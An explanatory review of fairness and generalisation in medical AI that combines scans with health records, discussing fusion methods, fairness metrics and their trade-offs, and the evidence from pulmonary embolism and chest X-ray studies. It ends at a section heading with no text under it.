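# Fairness and generalisation of medical AI that combines several types of patient data

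## What does it mean for a model that combines data types to be fair and to generalise?

Multimodal medical AI is software that makes a single prediction about a patient from two or more kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results. Researchers call each kind of data a modality, and the step that joins them fusion. The idea follows clinical practice, where doctors rarely read a scan without knowing something about the patient. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 87% of radiologists said that clinical information significantly affected their interpretation.

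A model that combines data types is fair if it works about as well for women as for men, for the young as for the old, and for patients of different races. It generalises if the accuracy measured at the hospital that supplied its training data (the past cases from which it learned) holds at another hospital. A good overall accuracy figure doesn't establish either. Adding another data type could improve or worsen both fairness and generalisation. A health record might make up for a scan that the model reads poorly, but it might also carry unequal past care into the prediction, since patients who rarely saw a doctor have little in their record.

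### Modalities and fusion

*The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical data into images, clinical text, structured records, physiological signals, molecular data and readings from wearable devices. Images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of tissue slides. Structured records contain diagnoses, medicines and laboratory values, and together with clinical text they make up health record data. Physiological signals are recordings over time, such as an electrocardiogram. Molecular data include the genotype, a person's set of genetic variants. These data types also differ in form. An X-ray is a grid of pixel values, a note is a string of words, and a row of laboratory results may contain only twenty numbers. There are three usual ways to combine them, a step called fusion.

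Huang and colleagues use a case like this to explain why an image alone is not enough. A 67-year-old woman has a cough, her chest X-ray shows a hazy patch low in the right lung, and her record shows a fever and a raised white blood cell count. Together with the fever and blood result, the patch suggests pneumonia, but on its own it could be collapsed lung tissue, fluid or even cancer.

In early fusion, a neural network first turns her X-ray into a list of numbers, or features, that summarise it. Suppose there are 500. The developer appends the 20 numbers from her record and trains one model on all 520. The image network stays as it was. (Early fusion can also join the raw inputs, with no feature step.)

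Joint fusion also appends the record to the image features, but training passes the error in the final prediction back through the join to adjust the image network too. Over many patients, the network can learn image features that are useful given what the record already supplies.

Late fusion keeps two complete models apart until the end. Say the image model puts her probability of pneumonia at 0.60 and the clinical model, which has only the record, puts it at 0.90. The simplest rule takes the average:

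p = (p_image + p_clinical)/2

This gives 0.75. Developers can also weight one model more heavily, take a majority vote among several, or train another small model on the separate predictions. *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks*, a study of blood clots in the lung, compared seven fusion designs, including plain averaging.

Of the 17 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 11 used early fusion, and no strategy was best across medical fields. Fused models were usually more accurate than single-modality models. However, an average gain can be spread very unevenly, as the averaging rule shows.

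Suppose a second patient is just as ill as the first but belongs to a group whose X-rays the image model tends to score too low. The image model gives him 0.40, compared with her 0.60. If the clinical model gives both patients 0.90, their averages are 0.65 and 0.75, so fusion halves the difference. But if he has had less contact with doctors and his record lists little as a result, the clinical model might give him only 0.60. His average is then 0.50, and the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.25. The numbers are invented, but the same averaging rule and image model produce both outcomes.

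### Measures of performance

Most of these models estimate a patient's risk as a number between 0 and 1. To act on it, a clinician needs a threshold above which the software flags the patient. Some measures assess the risk estimates, and others assess the flags.

The most common metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags at the chosen threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

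Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through all of these on a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They had data on 894 women, 434 of them with cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and did not flag 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a specificity of 64%. The threshold was deliberately low, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated properly.

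Although the AUROC was high, at 0.91, 23% more women had cancer than the model's risks implied. The model was miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match the observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for major surgery.

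The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a condition whom the model wrongly labels as healthy. For a single disease, it is 1 minus the sensitivity. Chest X-ray models often predict many diseases at once, plus a label for "no finding". For these models, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, count how often patients who have a finding are labelled "no finding". They treat this as the main error to worry about in triage, because a patient marked as healthy goes to the back of the queue, while a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor.

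### Equal AUROC, unequal care

A subgroup gap is the difference in a given performance measure between demographic groups. With more than two groups, researchers often use the difference between the best and worst groups, as *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* does for AUROC and underdiagnosis. A gap means little without its measure, because a model can have no gap on one measure and a large gap on another.

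Suppose a model gives each patient a score. In group A, ill patients average 2 and well patients average 0. In group B, both averages are 0.5 lower, at 1.5 and −0.5. Within each of these four sets of patients, scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation 1. Group B's scores might be lower because its records list fewer past diagnoses, which would reduce the scores of ill and well patients alike.

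The AUROC is the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random well patient. It depends on how far apart the two sets of scores are, and their means differ by 2 in both groups. The difference between the two patients' scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 in both groups, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

If both groups share a threshold of 1, the model catches 84% of ill patients in group A but only 69% in group B. The threshold lies one standard deviation below the average score of ill patients in A, but only half a standard deviation below it in B. Specificity is higher in B, at 93% compared with 84% in A. Out of every 100 ill patients, the model misses 16 in group A and 31 in group B, almost twice as many. A table of AUROCs would not show this gap, because the AUROC is the same in both groups.

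Calibration also fails. If half the patients in each group are ill, a score of exactly 1 corresponds to a 50% chance of illness in group A and a 73% chance in group B, so any single formula for converting scores into risks must be wrong for at least one group.

Real chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports largely consistent AUROCs across groups. But with one threshold for all patients, the rate of false "no finding" results among Black patients was 3 percentage points above the 20% target in one dataset and 5 points above it in another. The paper rightly adds that most such shifts mean the model behaves differently for a group, not that it is worse at telling ill patients from well ones, though this distinction does not help a patient who is wrongly sent home.

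Conversely, AUROC can differ between groups for reasons that have little to do with how the model treats patients. Ranking patients by risk is easier when a group contains some very sick and some very healthy people. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes two opioid-risk models whose AUROC was higher in Black patients than in White patients. Black patients varied more in their predicted risk, and most of the AUROC difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with White patients who had similar characteristics.

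Sample size is a further trap. Small groups give noisy estimates, and a difference that fails to reach statistical significance may only mean that there were too few patients to detect it. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, ask instead how many patients it takes to show that two groups' sensitivities lie within a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25. For a model that truly performs alike in both, with a quarter of patients in the smaller group, they need about 1,200 in total if a quarter have the disease and about 30,700 if 1% do. (Both figures allow an 80% chance of success.)

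### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

To turn fairness into something testable, write Ŷ = 1 when the model flags a patient, Y = 1 when the patient has the disease, and G for the patient's group, a or b. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Feng, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend criteria of this sort for sharing out resources in proportion, or where past diagnoses are themselves biased. For diagnosis it is usually a poor fit. A model that found breast cancer without a single error would fail demographic parity between women and men, because far more women have the disease. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made the general form of this objection and proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity compares only people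 who have the condition:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

In medical terms this is equal sensitivity. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies it to a tool for urinary infections in children, where it means that an infected child has the same chance of a high-risk result whatever the child's race. Equalised odds adds the same demand for people without the condition:

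P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

It therefore requires equal sensitivity and specificity. A perfect model satisfies both alternatives. The model in the worked example violates both. If one patient in ten is ill, it also violates demographic parity, because it flags 23% of group A and 13% of group B.

One might hope to satisfy every reasonable criterion at once. When the disease is more common in one group, that is generally impossible, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed it for scores that predict reoffending, with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no test. If p is the share of the group with the condition, then

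false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. In both groups, the model has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of patients who have the disease) and a PPV of 50% (half of the patients it flags have the disease). The false positive rate must then be 20% in the first group and 9% in the second, so the model fails equalised odds. Equalising the false positive rates would make either the sensitivity or the PPV differ between the groups.

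Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores without a threshold. Unless the groups have the same disease rate or prediction is perfect, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients in every group, and the same average score for well patients in every group. The same limit applies when the conditions only have to hold approximately.

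X-ray data show this conflict. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that ill women and ill younger patients were generally more likely to receive a false "no finding". Yet the model's "no finding" reports tended to be correct more often for women and younger patients, because fewer of them were ill. Someone who measured only how often these reports were correct would conclude that the model favoured these groups. Which criterion to prioritise depends on the potential harm, and for a disease that is dangerous to miss, there is a good case for starting with sensitivity.

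### Levelling down

A developer can meet a chosen fairness criterion in ways that leave patients much better or much worse off. In the worked example, either of two changes to the thresholds would satisfy equalised odds exactly.

| Thresholds | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Specificity, A | Specificity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both groups | 84% | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| 1 for A, 0.5 for B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
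| 1.5 for A, 1 for B | 69% | 69% | 93% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold for group B finds 15 more of every 100 ill patients in that group, but also causes more false alarms there. Raising the threshold for group A spares that group some false alarms, but misses 15 more of every 100 ill patients in it and finds no more in group B. Both changes reduce the gap to zero, so a paper that reported only the gap would make them look equally good.

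The second change is levelling down, which narrows a subgroup gap by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods produce it almost by default. Those methods require equality between groups and then maximise overall accuracy. They lose the least accuracy by changing the uncertain cases in each group, adding flags in one and removing them in the other. In cancer screening, some of the people whose flags are removed have cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as a sensitivity that none may fall below. This "levelling up" also has drawbacks, mostly extra false positives, but it benefits the patients it is meant to help.

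### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

All the formulas assume that each person has a group label, but datasets define that label in different ways. Self-reported race is the category a person chooses from a list. It reflects social identity, and in the United States it is associated with differences in income, insurance and treatment. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or origin, though American records mostly use it to mark whether someone is Hispanic or Latino. Genetic ancestry describes the populations a person's DNA comes from. Researchers estimate it by comparing the person's genetic variants with those of reference groups, and the result is often a set of proportions with no sharp boundaries between groups.

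Race, ethnicity and ancestry overlap, but one is a poor substitute for another. A recent immigrant from Ethiopia and a woman whose family has lived in Georgia for three centuries may both tick "Black" and have very different ancestry. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe race and ethnicity as partly social constructs and note that a person's answer can vary with age, social position and acculturation. The way datasets record these answers adds further distortions. MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays that they used, lists "Hispanic" alongside "Black" and "White", so a Black Hispanic patient is recorded as either Black or Hispanic, but not both.

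Whether to group patients by race or by ancestry depends on the suspected cause of the gap. Race is better suited to testing whether unequal care has affected the records, and ancestry to testing whether a genetic predictor works in people whose variants were rare in its training data.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

Validation means testing a model on patients it did not learn from, and some forms of validation are much stronger tests than others. In internal validation, the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. The developer may set some patients aside at random, or use each portion of the data once as the test set (cross-validation). Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling a random split "independent". The two groups of patients still share the same hospital, machines and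 staff.

Temporal validation tests the model on later patients, usually at the same place. Authors disagree about whether it counts as external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, class it as external, while *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* puts it between internal and external. Temporal validation can expose problems, and Van Calster and colleagues (2023) give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Over ten years in Britain and Ireland, its AUROC showed no steady decline, but its calibration became much worse. At the start it predicted 5.6% mortality when the actual rate was 4.1%, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

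A hospital considering a model developed elsewhere needs external validation in the narrower sense, a test of the fixed model on patients from an institution or population that was not involved in its development. Such a test exposes the model to distribution shift, which is any difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. The shift can arise because different patients enter the dataset (selection shift) or because staff and machines record them differently (measurement shift). External tests can also reveal a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease. For example, if the sickest patients at one hospital are all scanned with the same portable scanner, a model can score well there by recognising the scanner.

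A useful halfway design for developers with data from many sites is to build the model on all sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every site has been left out once. Collins and colleagues cite a British model for patients with covid-19 that was tested this way across nine regions, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77. The consistency is encouraging, but it concerns the average patient in each region, and they urge researchers to test performance by sex and ethnic group as well.

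Fairness needs to be tested on outside data, just as accuracy does. In the two-group example, lowering the threshold for group B to 0.5 made sensitivity 84% in both groups. At a second hospital, records for group B might be even thinner, and its scores might lie a full point below those of group A instead of half a point. Sensitivity in group B would then fall back to 69%, even though the AUROC would still be 0.92 in each group.

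## Does adding health records to images narrow the gaps between groups?

To tell whether health records narrow a gap, we need to know how large it was with images alone. The usual reference point is the 2021 chest X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, published when most papers on X-ray models reported a single accuracy figure for all patients.

### The image-only baseline

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on each of three public X-ray collections, from a Boston hospital, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three combined (707,626 images). They gave the networks only the images and applied the same threshold to every patient. The networks' average AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best published results of the time.

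Only the Boston data listed race and insurance. In that data, the network missed disease more often in women, younger patients, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. If the model were simply less accurate for those groups, it should have made more errors of both kinds. The pattern matches group B in the earlier worked example, whose scores were all too low. A second data type could correct this kind of shift or add another.

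The NIH data were an exception. Men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates there, although the estimate for the over-80s came from very few X-rays. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, and this kind of selection can affect even which group is underdiagnosed more often.

The researchers thought the data probably caused the gaps and expected other algorithms to show them too. Software had extracted the diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports, so if doctors overlook disease more often in some groups, the labels contain the same errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* still found especially large age gaps in a newer model tested on the Boston X-rays.

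### How records can help, and how they can mislead

A model can use health records to estimate how likely a disease was before the scan. For example, recent surgery and cancer both raise the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, so a faint defect in an artery is more likely to be a clot in a patient with either. This information can offset a group's low image scores if the group's records are about as complete as those of other groups.

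Health records often contain much more about some patients than others. In *INSPECT*, a dataset of Stanford patients who had CT scans for suspected embolism (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023), the median patient had 5,080 entries in the record, but the range was 7 to 741,873. That range partly reflects how ill people were and partly how often they saw a doctor. Even basic facts are more likely to be recorded for patients who have more contact with care. In the Boston X-ray data, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* found a body mass index for 70% of patients, and those patients tended to have had more X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that poorer patients may have fewer contacts with the health system.

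Records also contain doctors' decisions. In *RadFusion*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a model for embolism that receives the latest value of each of 22 laboratory tests and whether the patient had each test. The D-dimer, a common blood test for clots, appears in the records for 580 of their 1,837 scans. A model can learn to treat an ordered test as a sign that the doctor was worried. This is useful if doctors suspect clots equally readily in everyone, but if they are slower to suspect them in some patients, the model learns the same bias.

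Some measurements also mean different things in different patients. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, give the example of creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Muscle produces it, so a frail old person with little muscle can have a reassuring result even when their kidneys are failing. They also warn that notes from the first hours of intensive care, which staff write under stress, may contain biases that a model then reproduces.

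Combining data types adds another problem, because some patients never have every type collected. The cancer review *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models* calls this modality-access bias: advanced scans and molecular tests are more common in well-funded hospitals, so a dataset of patients who have every type over-represents people who are already advantaged. Nawaz and colleagues add that biases from different modalities can compound. These biases can also offset each other, and only an experiment can show which happens in a given model.

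### RadFusion: smaller gaps by race and age

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments. They collected CT scans from 1,794 Stanford patients, and two radiologists labelled each scan. The record data covered the 12 months before the scan and included diagnoses, medicines, vital signs and laboratory tests, along with age, sex, race and smoking. One model used the scans, a second used the records, and the fused model averaged their probabilities (late fusion).

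On the 190 test patients, 110 of whom had an embolism, the AUROC was 0.796 from images alone, 0.922 from records alone and 0.946 from both. Sensitivity was 56% with images alone, 80% with records alone and 88% with both. The table shows sensitivity by group on the full test set, with the gap in brackets.

| Groups compared | Images alone | Records alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / all other races | 52% / 68% (0.158) | 80% / 81% (0.009) | 87% / 90% (0.030) |
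| Women / men | 59% / 54% (0.052) | 86% / 74% (0.116) | 91% / 85% (0.059) |
| Over 80 / 80 or under | 62% / 54% (0.080) | 77% / 82% (0.048) | 87% / 89% (0.015) |

Adding health records to images cut the race gap by four-fifths and the age gap by about as much, but slightly widened the sex gap. Sensitivity rose in all six groups, so neither gap narrowed because a group did worse.

Fusion narrowed the gap between age groups because the two models erred in opposite directions. The image model missed more of the younger patients and the record model missed more of the older ones, so averaging the models largely cancelled these errors. For sex, both models missed more men, so averaging could not cancel the errors, and the fused model's gap fell between those of the two models.

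The image model missed White patients more often, the reverse of the X-ray finding for Black and Hispanic patients. The table groups Black, Asian and Pacific Islander patients together as "all other races", so it cannot show whether adding records helped or harmed any one of these groups.

Some of the narrowing is also almost automatic, because a model that catches nearly every ill patient leaves little room for a gap in sensitivity. The relative gap in missed cases grew. With images alone, men were 1.1 times as likely as women to have their embolism missed. With both data types, they were 1.7 times as likely, even though far fewer patients of either sex were missed. The difference in AUROC between women and men, however, fell from 0.114 with images alone to 0.017 with both.

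The larger problem is that few patients had an embolism. The published rates imply 79 White patients and 31 patients of other races. If the fused model had missed one more of those 31, its race gap would have vanished. By a rough calculation from the same counts, the 95% confidence interval for the race gap is about −0.04 to 0.36 for the image-only model and about −0.10 to 0.16 for the fused model. By that calculation, none of the nine gaps in the table differs clearly from zero.

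Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 28 patients who had clots only in the smallest arteries. Doctors often leave such clots untreated. These are the gaps in sensitivity among the remaining 162 patients.

| Gap by | Images alone | Records alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.178 | 0.076 | 0.017 |
| Sex | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Age | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.023 |

In this second analysis, fusion appears to remove the sex gap, and the age gap is smallest with records alone. The race gap from records grew about eightfold and changed direction, with the model now doing better for White patients. A stable result should not change this much when 28 people are dropped. The fused model also seems to have used a lower threshold this time, because its specificity fell from 90% to 84% on the same 80 patients without an embolism. It detected 95% of the patients who had one, so any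 comparison of missed cases between groups depends on about four patients.

The paper concludes that combining data types improved accuracy without introducing large gaps in sensitivity between groups, but did not consistently make the model fairer than using one type alone.

### INSPECT: a large gap by age

Two 2026 audits, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* and *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, examine the same disease in the much larger INSPECT dataset (23,248 scans from 19,402 patients). Both test the same three image encoders, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, and their main figures match, so they are better treated as one experiment than as two independent ones.

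An encoder is the network that extracts features from an image. These three had already learned from large collections of medical images, and the auditors did not train them further on the embolism scans. They trained only a small classifier on the encoders' output, with and without health record data, for eight tasks: diagnosing embolism and predicting seven later outcomes.

Adding health records to images barely improved predictions, raising AUROC by at most 0.003, except for a gain of 0.017 when BiomedCLIP predicted readmission to hospital. Underdiagnosis differed greatly by age, with rates of 0.63–0.80 at ages 18–40 and 0.31–0.41 at ages 75–90. Gaps by age were larger than gaps by sex and by race or ethnicity on all eight tasks.

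A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. INSPECT's standard test set has 389 patients aged 18 to 39. If embolism were as common among them as in the whole test set, about 70 would have had one, enough to measure an underdiagnosis rate to within roughly 11 percentage points. Using a single threshold for all patients could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and with two of the encoders it was only 0.508 in younger patients, barely better than random guessing.

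RadFusion could not have detected this pattern because it divided patients at age 80, which puts a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old in the same group. Its image model did miss more of the younger group, so the two studies agree on direction, as far as they can be compared.

The age gap seems more likely to come from general-purpose encoders that nobody has adapted to the task than from anything inherent in CT scans of young people. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) reports that software designed to find clots had a sensitivity of 87.4% in patients under 40 and 88.0% in those aged 65 and over. The software's sensitivity varied somewhat more by race, at 88.5% for White, 85.9% for Black and 83.6% for Hispanic patients.

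The auditors also reduced the age gap without better data by using adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second network cannot recover the patient's age from its internal features. With MedImageInsight, this cut the gap from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered AUROC by 0.011. The effect was unreliable with BiomedCLIP.

### Why the embolism studies disagree about records

Adding records to images raised the AUROC by 0.150 in RadFusion but by only 0.003 in the audits. This difference is odd because both sets of patients came from Stanford and had scans for the same suspected disease. The original INSPECT paper helps to explain it, because Huang and colleagues (2023) tested their own models on the data that the auditors later used. These are the AUROCs for diagnosing embolism.

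| Study | Images alone | Records alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.796 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Huang and colleagues (2023) | 0.721 | 0.677–0.681 | 0.761–0.771 |
| The audits | 0.680–0.684 | not given | at most 0.003 above images |

The middle row shows that INSPECT's records contain useful information about embolism, since fusing them with the scans added 0.040 to 0.050. The records predicted death within a month far better than the scans did, with an AUROC of 0.923 compared with 0.794. Any reasonable way of adding those records to a scan of that quality should produce a large improvement, but the audits found almost none on any task.

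The results most likely differ because the studies represented the records differently. Huang and colleagues (2023) used two methods. One counted how often each code appeared in a patient's record and gave the counts to a set of decision trees. The other used MOTOR, a model already trained on Stanford's records to predict the time until later events. The auditors' version must have lost most of the information these methods kept, either in the record features or in the step that joined them to the images. The auditors conclude that fusion cannot compensate for weak image features. The mortality figures count against this, since good record features would easily have made up for weak images.

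The image models also differed. The earlier INSPECT model used an encoder that its developers had fine-tuned on embolism scans, and it processed the slices of each scan in sequence. All three frozen encoders scored lower than that model. Records normally have more room to help when the image model is weak, so these lower scores make the tiny gain in the audits harder to explain.

In the first two rows, records alone scored an AUROC of 0.922 in one Stanford dataset and about 0.68 in another, INSPECT. One likely reason is that the first dataset was labelled by hand, while a language model assigned the INSPECT diagnoses from radiology reports. Any mistakes it made would lower the AUROC.

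Another concern is that Zhou and colleagues chose scans to get similar numbers with and without embolism, and removed poor-quality scans. They describe a random split into training and test patients, yet 35% of the training scans showed an embolism, compared with 58% of the test scans, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. In INSPECT, 18% of the test scans were positive, which is closer to what a hospital would see.

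The RadFusion records may also have contained hints of the diagnosis. The researchers removed diagnosis codes from the day before the scan and from the same hospital visit, but they describe no similar step for medicines. If a doctor suspected a clot and started a blood thinner before the scan, the model's input could have included that prescription. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would make the records look more useful than they are, especially for patients whose doctors were quick to suspect a clot.

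The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. RadFusion improved on a mediocre image model by 0.150, but on records alone by only 0.024. The second comparison suggests that the scans contributed less than the records, which is strange for a disease that doctors diagnose from the scan.

So the audits are only weak evidence that records are useless, and RadFusion is only weak evidence that they are as powerful as its figure of 0.922 suggests. The INSPECT baselines probably give the most realistic estimate of what records add to accuracy, a gain of about 0.05. They don't include results by group, however, so they can't show whether records affect fairness.

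### Gaps in models built mainly on records

Models can perform unevenly across groups even with good record data. Roller and colleagues tested three models that combine clinical text with structured data, such as age and vital signs, but use no images. They found gaps between groups, but could not determine whether combining data types caused them because they did not compare each model with a version that used only one type of data.

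The first model predicts death in an American intensive care unit from the first 48 hours of data. Its AUROC was similar for White patients (0.89) and Black patients (0.86), but its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. AUPRC averages the positive predictive value over the full range of sensitivities, so it falls when a larger share of alarms are false.

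A slightly smaller share of Black patients died (9%, compared with 11% of White patients), which would lower their AUPRC a little even if the model worked equally well for both groups. Only 24 Black patients in the test set died, and the 95% interval for their AUPRC runs from 0.23 to 0.63. The difference between Black and White patients was significant on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. The differences between men and women, Hispanic and White patients, and Asian and White patients were not significant.

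The second model predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days, using data from a German transplant centre. AUROC was similar for men (0.95) and women (0.94), but AUPRC was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. Rarer failures cannot explain the women's lower AUPRC, because failures made up a slightly larger share of their test data than of the men's. AUPRC was also lower in patients over 75 (0.51) than in those under 30 (0.72), which fits the problem with creatinine. The test set had only 297 patients, though each contributed many visits, and Roller and colleagues ran no significance test for this task.

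The third model sorts patients arriving by ambulance at a German emergency department into four levels of urgency. It found 86% of the most urgent cases overall, 78% of those in children and 67% of those in patients with no recorded age. In women, 16% of its most urgent alerts were correct, compared with 27% in men.

The model included rules written by experts, which mattered a great deal for children. Without the rules, the model found 28% of the most urgent children and 45% of the most urgent patients overall. The rules also caused many more false alarms. All of these figures are uncertain because the dataset contains just 18 children in the top category and a manual check suggested that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong.

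### Which gaps moved

Broader tests do not show that combining data types generally narrows the gaps. *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined intensive care records with chest X-rays and found that fusion "does not inherently improve fairness". The remaining gaps came mostly from unequal sensitivity between groups. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added X-rays and notes to structured records, and fairness measures stayed about the same. Changing how models are trained may help more. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), a model that learned how much weight to give each type of record data produced more even results than equal weighting did.

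The evidence leans towards health records narrowing the gaps between racial groups. Sensitivity gaps fell in RadFusion, and the AUROC gap between Black and White patients fell in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a heart failure study in which the age gap widened. Neither result is secure. The earlier calculation by Watson and colleagues implies that showing two groups' sensitivities are close requires about 300 ill patients, and RadFusion had 110. For sex, we can't tell whether the gap narrows or widens, because the result in RadFusion changes with the measure and with the choice of patients.

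With images alone, the largest and best-established gap is between age groups, but the effect of adding records is also least clear for this gap. The only study that reported a narrower age gap split its patients at 80, so it did not measure the effect on young patients separately. The audits that examined under-40s separately added records in a form that hardly changed the predictions, so they could not show whether fuller records would help the young patients whom the image models miss.

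## Should the model be told a patient's age, sex or race?

Demographic details often enter a multimodal model along with the health record. RadFusion's record model received each patient's age, sex and race as well as laboratory results, so that experiment can't show which of them narrowed the gaps. A network can work out a patient's race from many medical images, so a model that uses these images could still treat patients differently by race even if its developer leaves the demographic details out.

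### Leaving race out does not hide it

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard neural networks to predict self-reported race from images alone, a task radiologists had widely assumed was almost impossible. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside sets of chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

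The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55), and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks still worked on X-rays that had been filtered until they were unrecognisable to radiologists, and one-ninth of an image was usually enough. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group reached an AUROC of only 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary network. Differences in disease may therefore explain part of the result, although balancing a dataset usually also shrinks it, which alone would lower accuracy.

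Ultrasound videos of the heart reveal much less. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks at Stanford and tested them at a Los Angeles hospital. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, but race with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then skewed the training data so that most White patients were men and most other patients were women. As they increased the imbalance, the AUROC for race rose to about 0.84, because the network was recognising sex. Real datasets contain many milder imbalances, and a list of each patient's other illnesses alone separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62.

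The widest survey so far, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.3 million tissue slides of 25 organs from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Averaged over organs, the AUROC for predicting demographics from the slides was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. Race was easiest to predict from skin (0.793), and prediction from the pancreas was close to chance (0.526).

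Some of this may be because doctors take samples for different reasons in different groups. When Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the AUROC for race fell by just 0.012 on average. A stricter method, which also grouped patients by diagnosis during training, lowered the average to 0.594. Grouping patients at random produced most of the same drop (0.607), so the drop reflects the training method more than the diagnoses. The AUROC for skin slides was still 0.728 under the stricter method, and pigment in the outer layer is one plausible reason. All the slides came from one health system with central staining and scanning, and nobody has repeated the survey elsewhere.

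The argument that the model can infer a patient's demographics from the image anyway is strong for chest X-rays and weak for slides of the pancreas. Chen and colleagues also point out that a network that can predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Its use of race depends on whether race helps to predict the label in the training data, and researchers have to test for it in each model.

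### Heart failure: a smaller racial gap, partly by levelling down

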